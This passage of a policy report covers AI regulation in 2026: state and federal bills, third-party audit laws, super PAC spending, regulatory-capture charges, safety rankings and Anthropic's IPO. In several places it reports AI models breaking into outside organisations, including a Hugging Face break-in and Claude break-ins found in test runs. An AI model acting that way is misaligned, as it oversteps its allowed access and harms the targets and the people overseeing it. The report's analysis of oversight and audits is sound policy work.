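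SB 53 uses those figures to define the catastrophes that developers must plan for. Anthropic's draft would also use them to determine when a court could stop a model, but it would require the danger to be imminent, which makes the test much harder to meet. The Hugging Face break-in would have fallen far short of it. Cimino says that a developer would have had to report such a break-in, but that the Commerce Department could not have used the law to halt the model.

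Anthropic had a reason to fear a government with broad powers. In February the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon, and in June the administration forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock accepted that someone who distrusted the president might sensibly want to limit his emergency powers, but that distrust does not explain why California or New York should lose the power to suspend a model. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the draft to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down.

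### Who paid for the campaigns

Companies and their executives also try to influence who gets elected. In August 2025, investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The group supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Fortune (2025) put its initial budget at $100 million.

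Leading the Future's first filing with the Federal Election Commission, its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), shows $50.1 million in contributions by the end of 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, which the filing attributes equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. The next *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), for January to March, shows only one new contribution, another $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz.

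Neither filing lists any spending on campaign advertisements. The main committee instead gave money to other groups, including American Mission, which backs Republicans, and Think Big, which backs Democrats. By April the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is nearly twice the $75.1 million in the two filings, and part of the difference may be promised money or gifts to affiliates. One affiliate, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors, according to a guide to the network in Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed.

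Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its February announcement, Anthropic presented the first gift as a response to the "vast resources" of groups opposed to regulation. In July, it added that neither gift could be used to influence an election. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei had also personally given $1 million.

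The restriction on Anthropic's gifts is weaker than it sounds, because the gifts can free up other money for elections. Suppose an organisation has $20 million from Anthropic that it can spend only on public education, and $20 million from other donors with no conditions. It can pay for all its education work with Anthropic's money and spend the other donors' money on elections. Without Anthropic's gift, it would have had to divide the unrestricted $20 million between education and elections.

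### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first big target was Bores, who was running for Congress in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. By February its network had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm had responded with $450,000 in support, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) puts the totals by the June vote at more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him. Sledge's count from federal records is slightly lower, at $21.3 million for both sides combined, or about two fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

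Leading the Future had wanted to keep Bores, an author of an AI law, out of Congress. Bores lost, but to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and did not oppose regulation. The result does not show that the group's advertisements caused Bores's defeat, because his supporters outspent it by nearly two to one.

Leading the Future also lost some support because of the attack. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million because OpenAI employees objected so strongly. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Public First Action, by contrast, raised $20 million in ten days around the primary, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

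### The November results

By autumn the industry's money had become a liability for some candidates. Sledge found that the two networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Meta asked for the return of $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its own election effort. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

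The table lists some of the main races, drawn from Stan, NDTV Profit, UA.News (*Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*) and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (*Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

| Race | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| House primary, North Carolina (March) | Public First: over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Won narrowly |
| House primary, New York (June) | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Lost |
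| Senate, South Carolina | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a linked super PAC: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Lost |
| House, Montana | Leading the Future's Republican arm: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Lost |
| House, California | Public First: $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener | Won |
| Governor, Florida | Leading the Future: over $2 million for Byron Donalds | Won, but came out in favour of state AI regulation |

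Leading the Future's congressional candidates won more often than Public First's (41 of 48, against 10 of 17), but many of them were in safe seats and would have won anyway. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looked at the twelve competitive races that had been called by the morning after the election and found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine. These figures combine the two industries, so they do not measure the AI groups' results alone.

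The Graham race shows how little of an election result spending can explain. Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points, and Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that public anger about data centres and a national swing also helped Democrats win control of Congress. Democrats might have won many of these seats even if neither network had spent anything.

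Leading the Future may still benefit from its spending. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a friendly minority can block a bill or demand changes. But the law the group wants, which would override state laws, also needs 60 votes. If Congress passes nothing, SB 53 and the RAISE Act stay in force.

### Is it regulatory capture?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. A year later Sacks dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

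The Associated Press story carried by ABC News said the companies might also benefit from their warnings by winning public favour, setting the terms of their own oversight, and presenting themselves to investors as cautious leaders shortly before selling shares. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracted from harm AI was already doing, for example in war. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training.

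Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, thinks the charge is plainly false. His best evidence is that AI leaders voiced these fears before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence in 2013, Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, and Altman said something similar ten months before he co-founded OpenAI. Alexander adds that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn people, and several researchers gave up valuable shares when they resigned. In a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something as bad.

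All this makes it hard to believe that the leaders invented the danger to sell their products. Their warnings have also worked against them in at least one way, since the nonprofits that sued in November quoted them in their complaint. But Alexander's evidence is about what the leaders believe, and sincere people can still write rules that suit their companies. In the 2015 essay that Alexander quotes, Altman already wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and nearly every founder of an AI company would count themselves among the good guys.

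Sacks's charge is weak in the case of SB 53 because of the law's terms. Salop and Scheffman would expect an incumbent that wanted to hurt small rivals to oppose exemptions for them, but Anthropic supported a law that exempts a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence, which has no product, from the heaviest duties. Anthropic probably gained an advantage over Meta and xAI because they had more to change, but neither is a struggling newcomer, and the public gets the disclosures whether or not Anthropic benefits.

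OpenAI's September 2026 proposal is slightly more open to the charge. It would cover only the few companies with the most powerful models and would exempt open models, but coverage would depend on a model's capabilities rather than the company's size. A new lab with one very capable model and no revenue would have to meet the same requirements as OpenAI. There is a good safety argument for this, since a dangerous model is no safer at a small company, but OpenAI could afford the cost far more easily.

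Anthropic's draft does much to protect every large developer, including OpenAI, from regulators and state courts, though it does little to keep competitors out. That fits the definition of regulatory capture better than anything in SB 53 does, even if the people who wrote the draft sincerely worry about extinction. Bullock expects stronger bills on embedded auditors to be introduced in Congress in the coming months. If Anthropic supports one that would restrict it more than its own draft would, the charge of regulatory capture will be much weaker.

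## Laws that require outside scrutiny

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily admitted outside evaluators in autumn 2026 and could later ask them to leave. A law can take that choice away from a company. It can also determine who the evaluators are, what they may see, and what the public learns.

Laws requiring outside scrutiny already exist in the European Union (the AI Act and its accompanying Code of Practice), Illinois (SB 315, passed in 2026) and California (SB 813 and AB 1405). The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill in Congress. The table includes the White House Accord of September 2026 for comparison, although it is only a promise by the five incumbents and Nvidia.

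| Instrument | Whether to be examined | By whom | With what access | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Law requires tests; the Code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions | Company picks, but EU officials can also test models | Enough for thorough tests; officials can demand more | Full report goes to officials; the public may get a summary |
| SB 315 | Law requires a yearly audit from 2028 | Company picks an auditor with no financial ties to it | All materials reasonably necessary, under the company's security rules | Auditor's report, as redacted by the company |
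| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Company decides | Company picks; auditors of legal compliance must register from 2029 | Company decides | Company decides |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | Law would require yearly audits, and constant assessment of the largest developers | Company picks; the largest must use a licensed verifier | Materials, records, staff and systems | Report with redactions that officials can review |
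| White House Accord | Company has promised to be examined | Company decides | Not specified | Not specified |

No instrument takes the choice of examiner away from the company altogether.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, though they may do all the testing themselves. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft.

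The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show compliance with the Act. A developer that signs its safety chapter promises to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model, in addition to testing it internally. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. The first exception could be large, because the developer makes the initial comparison.

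After release, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow certain rules. The published terms of the autumn 2026 agreements in America do not include this promise.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which includes the terms on outside evaluators, and objected to other parts, especially those on copyright. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it may propose another way to comply, which need not involve outside evaluators.

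For the first year, the European Commission treated signatories that fell short as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An investigation could take many months, so an absence of fines by December would be little evidence that Meta or any other developer was complying.

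### Illinois checks companies against their own promises

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the only American AI law that requires third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). It applies to companies that develop the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, these companies must hire an auditor every year.

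The auditor checks whether the company has published a safety framework, followed it, and met the law's other disclosure duties, but does not have to judge whether the framework is any good. If a company promises to stop training at some level of danger and doesn't, the auditor can report it. A company that promised only to "consider appropriate measures" would probably pass, so the audit could encourage vaguer promises. A company that rewrites its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days, which is some deterrent.

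The auditor may see all "materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require the auditor to read them on site and forbid copying or note-taking. The law does not specifically mention interviews. Its whistleblower protections, like those in SB 53, do not cover employees who confide in an outside auditor.

The company receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as secrecy allows. Under the audit rules, the state's attorney general also gets only a redacted copy. The company may redact only on grounds such as trade secrets, security and public safety, whereas OpenAI's right to block METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol was not limited in this way.

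MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The field will also need standards, because the law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and few exist for AI safety. The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic agree on with evaluators in 2027 may become the practices that Illinois auditors follow in 2028.

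### California approves auditors but requires no audits

Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a California state agency must decide by 2028 how to recognise "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Developers do not have to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts the audits it covers must register first. Registered auditors may not take on a client if a financial or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct to the state.

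OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly backed both bills. Their support is weak evidence that they want compulsory scrutiny, since neither bill requires them to accept any. The bills may still help make compulsory scrutiny possible, because lawmakers can more easily require audits when there is a list of approved auditors. Under Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory, the bills could instead satisfy critics enough to prevent a mandate.

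Companies will also help shape the standards. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how to design useful tests, but they have an interest in tests that their employers can pass.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would combine mandatory audits with approved auditors. It would require developers of leading models to undergo a yearly audit much like Illinois's if, over three years, they had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI.

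Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have the heavier duty of hiring a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess them continuously. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. This goes well beyond checking that a company has kept its commitments, and there is no agreed way to weigh, for example, a new medicine against a small chance of disaster.

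The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not delay or soften the report before officials saw it. The company would publish a redacted version within 30 days. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could have the Commerce Department review any redaction they thought too broad.

The government could also order an extra assessment after a serious incident. The verifier would have a right to the records, staff and systems it needed, and would have to describe any important limits on its access. By contrast, METR and Redwood depended on what OpenAI offered them after the Hugging Face break-in.

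A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model without a judge's prior approval. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals only on new findings, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would instead let a federal court decide whether to suspend a model.

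The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, so Illinois could lose its audit requirement before any audit takes place. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July, with no later action by early September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

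### Why a company might want compulsory audits

A company that expects scrutiny anyway may prefer a law that imposes it on its rivals too. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would impose it on all the incumbents, while California's laws would not.

Even in Illinois, companies bear the same cost only if they all comply. If an audit cost $5 million, to use a made-up figure, a company that cared only about money might skip it and pay the fine, which in Illinois is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. At its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in $1 million in about eight minutes. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of $1 million a day, or $365 million for a year's refusal. In the EU, a company with $60 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.8 billion for breaching its obligations on AI models.

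Audits might also protect a company in court. Under an early version of SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer whose certified model injured someone had taken reasonable care, unless the victim showed otherwise. Legislators removed this clause. Under the final law, an audit that follows one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm.

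A critical audit can therefore hurt the company. Suppose a developer has a 30 per cent chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit. A clean audit that cut that chance to 25 per cent would reduce its expected loss by $50 million, while a critical audit that raised it to 50 per cent would increase its expected loss by $200 million. On those figures, an audit lowers the company's expected legal costs only if it has more than an 80 per cent chance of being clean. A developer that is confident in its safeguards might volunteer for an audit, but one that doubts them would do better not to.

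The other laws offer audited companies little more legal protection. SB 315 leaves every other legal remedy in place, and it requires auditors to describe any serious departure from the rules in terms a victim's lawyer could quote. The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes, but it has no similar shield for developers. European officials must consider a company's commitments under the Code when they set a fine, but that does not stop victims from suing.

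Large companies can also afford audits more easily. The same $5 million would be 1 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above Illinois's threshold and a far smaller share for Anthropic. For a laboratory that barely qualified for the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, it would be about 30 per cent of annual revenue but only 1.5 per cent of AI spending. These laboratories get most of their money from investors, so the share of AI spending is probably the better measure of the burden.

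Like SB 53, both laws would probably spare newcomers without revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, but they could still give incumbents an advantage over medium-sized rivals.

The FRONTIER Act also offers large developers the benefit of a single set of rules instead of one for each state. Illinois has tried to keep companies from using a federal law to avoid audits. Its SB 315 lets a company comply by following a federal law only if that law also requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's.

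### When the company still picks and pays

A mandatory audit may be a weak check if the company can choose a lenient auditor, as the Gujarat pollution experiment showed. Illinois prohibits a company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and doesn't allow payment to depend on the result. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire would therefore disqualify Goodfire from auditing Anthropic. But an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of winning next year's contract, and Illinois has no licensing body to discipline auditors for this.

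Illinois's law does not specify whether free computing credits from an AI developer count as payment or as a financial interest. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that METR used about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI for its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

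California's AB 1405 addresses the risk that auditors will go easy on a company they hope to work for, but legislators weakened it. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version barred auditors from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job with a client while they are taking part in its audit, so an auditor could apply to the company days after signing the report.

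The FRONTIER Act goes furthest. It would require verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the whole AI industry, which might disqualify Goodfire. Depending on how officials wrote the rules, this requirement could also raise questions about evaluators whose donors invest in AI companies. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. Bova and colleagues similarly propose taking payment back from auditors who miss a fault, but losing a licence would be a much heavier penalty because it would end the verifier's licensed work for every client.

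But the company would still choose its verifier, and none of these laws would assign auditors at random or pay them from a common fund, as was done in Gujarat. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests government assessment instead, which would prevent companies from choosing their examiners. It argues that, with only about five leading laboratories, this could be faster and more independent than building a private profession from scratch.

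Government testers have weaknesses too. The institute warns that required testing is of little use if the agency is understaffed and developers may release a model once a deadline passes. Governments may also be in disputes with the companies they test, as the Trump administration was with Anthropic in 2026.

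## When reputation makes companies give way

Companies sometimes give way to critics even when no law requires it. In May 2024, OpenAI dropped its threat to take back departing employees' shares within days of the first press reports. The clause was hard to defend, easy to remove, and offensive to people OpenAI could not easily replace. Critics of AI companies are rarely in such a strong position.

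### Who can make criticism expensive

Criticism costs a developer money only if customers, recruits, investors or officials act on it. Google and Meta have little to fear from customers, because they earn most of their money from advertising and few people would give up a search engine or Instagram over AI safety. OpenAI's users can switch to another chatbot in minutes. Anthropic's business customers take longer to switch, but they may ask hard questions before they sign a contract.

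Every developer needs researchers, and researchers read what critics say about developers. OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million election donation because employees objected. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had also worked at OpenAI. His departure embarrassed both companies because, as Fortune (2026) reported, he accused them of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety.

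OpenAI and Anthropic also depend more on outside investors than do Google and Meta, which can pay for much of their AI work from profits. Unhappy shareholders can sell their shares, but they cannot force a change of policy at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, or at Anthropic, where the founders have kept a majority of votes on general matters.

A company that presents itself as safe has more to lose from criticism. Suppose 1,000 researchers each accept $100,000 a year less than a competitor would pay because they believe their employer is careful. That belief saves the company $100 million a year. If critics change the minds of a fifth of the researchers, keeping that fifth could cost the company $20 million a year. A company whose staff never thought it was careful would not face this cost.

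Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, calls Anthropic "insidious" in *Anthropic delenda est* because it has popularised the idea that superintelligence can be built safely, as long as Anthropic builds it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm chatbots do now.

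Officials, by contrast, have attacked Anthropic for talking about safety too much. David Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering in October 2025, though Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged its leaders sincere. By July 2026, the company had strained its relations with policymakers, developers and business partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Conceding to one group of critics may therefore anger another.

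### What boycotts have achieved

Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) examined boycotts of American companies that newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Most of the companies did not publicly concede. They were more likely to do so if the boycott got a lot of press coverage or their sales had already been falling. A recent loss of reputation mattered mainly when the boycott also got press attention. The sample leaves out boycotts that newspapers didn't report, so it probably makes boycotts look more successful than they are.

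By these standards, the leading AI developers are difficult targets. They get plenty of press coverage, but their revenue is growing fast.

Companies can also respond to a boycott by publicising their good works. *Keeping Up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) studied 221 boycotts from the same period and found that the targeted companies did this more often after a boycott began. The increase was larger when the boycott attracted more press attention, when the company had a better reputation, and when it had already been publicising its good works.

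After Coxon resigned, Anthropic told reporters it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Four days after Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei offered to admit embedded evaluators. He may have already planned the offer, but it led to real access for METR, so a company's effort to look good can also have substantive results.

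One company's accident can damage its competitors' reputations too. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) used share prices to test this in the American chemical industry. When one company had an accident, other chemical companies' shares tended to fall as well. The effect weakened after the industry adopted Responsible Care, a set of common safety and environmental principles. The American programme began in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

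Responsible Care helped share prices more than it helped the environment. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, and found that members had not cut their pollution any faster and may have cut it more slowly. At the time, the programme had no real penalties for members that ignored its principles.

Something similar may be happening in AI. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents that followed OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic checked 141,000 past test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported a break-in by its own model in August. In September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Eleven days later,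 both companies signed the White House accord along with their main competitors. Like the early Responsible Care programme, the accord has no penalties, so it could improve the industry's reputation without changing much inside the companies.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies twice a year to make them easier to compare. For the edition published on 7 July 2026, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine developers, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* lists six grading categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

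Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral an F, according to the Korean newspaper report by 민 (2026), *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*. No company received an A in any of the six categories. Anthropic led in five of them, but the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements", as Krishan (2026) noted in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*.

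Grades like these can influence companies. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, followed several hundred American companies after an agency began rating their environmental record. Those with poor ratings later improved more than the others, especially if they were in heavily regulated industries or could improve cheaply. But an AI developer may ignore a bad grade if earning a better one would mean slowing down.

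Companies can decline to answer the survey. xAI answered it in 2025 and admitted that it had commissioned no independent tests of its model before release. In 2026 it did not answer, and neither did Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

The survey has at least made some facts public. In its 2025 answers, published by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that it had the final say over what its own reports included, and that the longest continuous access any evaluator had to the model before release was more than two weeks.

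Nobody seems to have traced a larger change in a company's conduct to the Index. Meta rose two places in July, but xAI fell three, and a company can move up a ranking because others do worse. The Index also found that the four companies with the best grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all recently weakened or dropped their own limits on dangerous development, so any pressure from the grades to keep those limits was not enough.

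Whistleblowing policies would be a good test of the Index's influence, since only OpenAI had published its own in full by July 2025. If companies with low marks published theirs soon afterwards and ungraded developers did not, that would suggest the Index had some effect. But with only nine companies, the evidence would be much weaker than in the environmental study.

### The "MisAnthropic" statement

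On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a short statement concluding that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself, weakening its own safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that served its interests. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 prominent signatories. The centre's newsletter, *AISN #86*, later put the total at more than 1,000.

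The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Some, such as Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, want AI development to slow down, while others, such as the entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon, want it to speed up. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) noted that one signatory, Igor Babuschkin, had co-founded xAI, a competitor.

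Anthropic's documents support parts of the statement. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, and in its registration statement it described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, as Mint reported. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The evidence for the charge about lobbying is more mixed, since Anthropic supported SB 53.

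The conclusion also depends on the standard applied. Four months earlier, Tegmark's institute had ranked Anthropic first of nine companies but graded it C+, so he could consistently think it was the safest of them and still unsafe. The researcher Nathan Lambert declined to sign because he found the text too strong.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said some organisations agreed privately but feared for their funding or their relationship with Anthropic. His centre's newsletter exaggerates when it calls Anthropic's leadership roughly the sole funder of AI safety work, since METR has raised tens of millions of dollars while refusing money from developers' employees. But Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. With more than $20 billion each at November's prices, they could give at least $112 billion, and groups that hope for some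 of it have a reason to stay quiet.

Anthropic did not immediately comment on the statement. In a message on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He did not mention the statement. Eleven days later he announced the six-week training delay. The statement probably did not cause it, because Anthropic had already warned investors of a delay in October.

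### What the share sale can tell us

Investors were eager to buy Anthropic's shares when it went public. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share, but set the price at $83 and sold far more shares than planned. An analyst quoted in The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) put orders at about six times the shares available. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the day at $97.17. About half of the institutions that applied got no shares, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

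With that much demand, critics could have put off many investors without any visible effect. If a quarter of the orders had disappeared, there would still have been 4.5 orders for every share. The statement also appeared on the day Anthropic set its price, when most investors had probably made up their minds.

A smaller effect on the price would be just as hard to see, because nobody knows what the price would have been without the criticism. If the criticism had lowered the offer price by 1 per cent, it would have cost the sellers more than $800 million, but that would not be visible in the first day's trading, when the shares moved by far more.

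Investors may not have seen the charges as bad news anyway, since a shareholder who cares mainly about profit could welcome evidence that Anthropic no longer promises to stop. But they did not react badly to caution either. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay. Other news may have contributed, and investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter.

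We can also learn little from the sale about recruits, staff or officials. It may even make employees harder to control, because those who can sell their shares have less to lose by resigning. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reported that Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing and called for a ban on self-improving AI. Resignations and refused job offers over the next year would be better evidence of the statement's effect than the first day's share price.

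### Costs that Anthropic has accepted

Amodei has answered the charge that Anthropic's caution is only for show. After Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised the company's draft bill, Amodei listed decisions that had required sacrifices, including strictly filtering biological questions, delaying the release of Mythos, supporting export controls, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions.

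The strongest example is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, because the company could have avoided it by giving in. Anthropic worried that the military might use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, and refused to lift its restrictions. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and labelled it a "supply chain risk". The department began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it on department work.

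Anthropic challenged this in two courts because the government had relied on two rules. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the department had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department under the other rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the law was concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why". Since Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, they thought the department could reasonably fear that it would block military work.

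The court therefore allowed the department to treat Anthropic's safeguards as a reason to exclude its products. The company's stand is hard to explain as marketing, although it may have won some customers and recruits.

Still, the restrictions Anthropic defended are fairly narrow. Krishan reports that Amodei was asked about a possible link between Claude and a strike on a girls' school in Iran. Amodei did not know how the military had used the system, but said even that use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

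Calvin's own list is mostly about speed: deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automated AI research, and the abandoned commitment to pause. The Pentagon dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money to control how customers use Claude, but much weaker evidence that it would give up its lead over OpenAI by slowing down.

### Copying the campaigns for hens

Some AI safety campaigners want to copy the methods that animal-welfare groups have used against food companies. In a typical campaign, a group privately asks one company for a specific change by a set date. If the company refuses, the group adds pressure in stages, with petitions, advertisements, protests and letters to its business partners. When the company agrees, the group publicly praises it, ends the campaign and moves on to a competitor, but keeps checking whether the company does what it promised.

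These campaigns have had some success. McDonald's promised in 2015 to switch to cage-free eggs in the United States within ten years, and reported that it had finished about two years early. The share of American laying hens kept without cages rose from about 6 per cent in 2015 to about 40 per cent in 2024, according to the Department of Agriculture. Laws against cages in California and other states also contributed.

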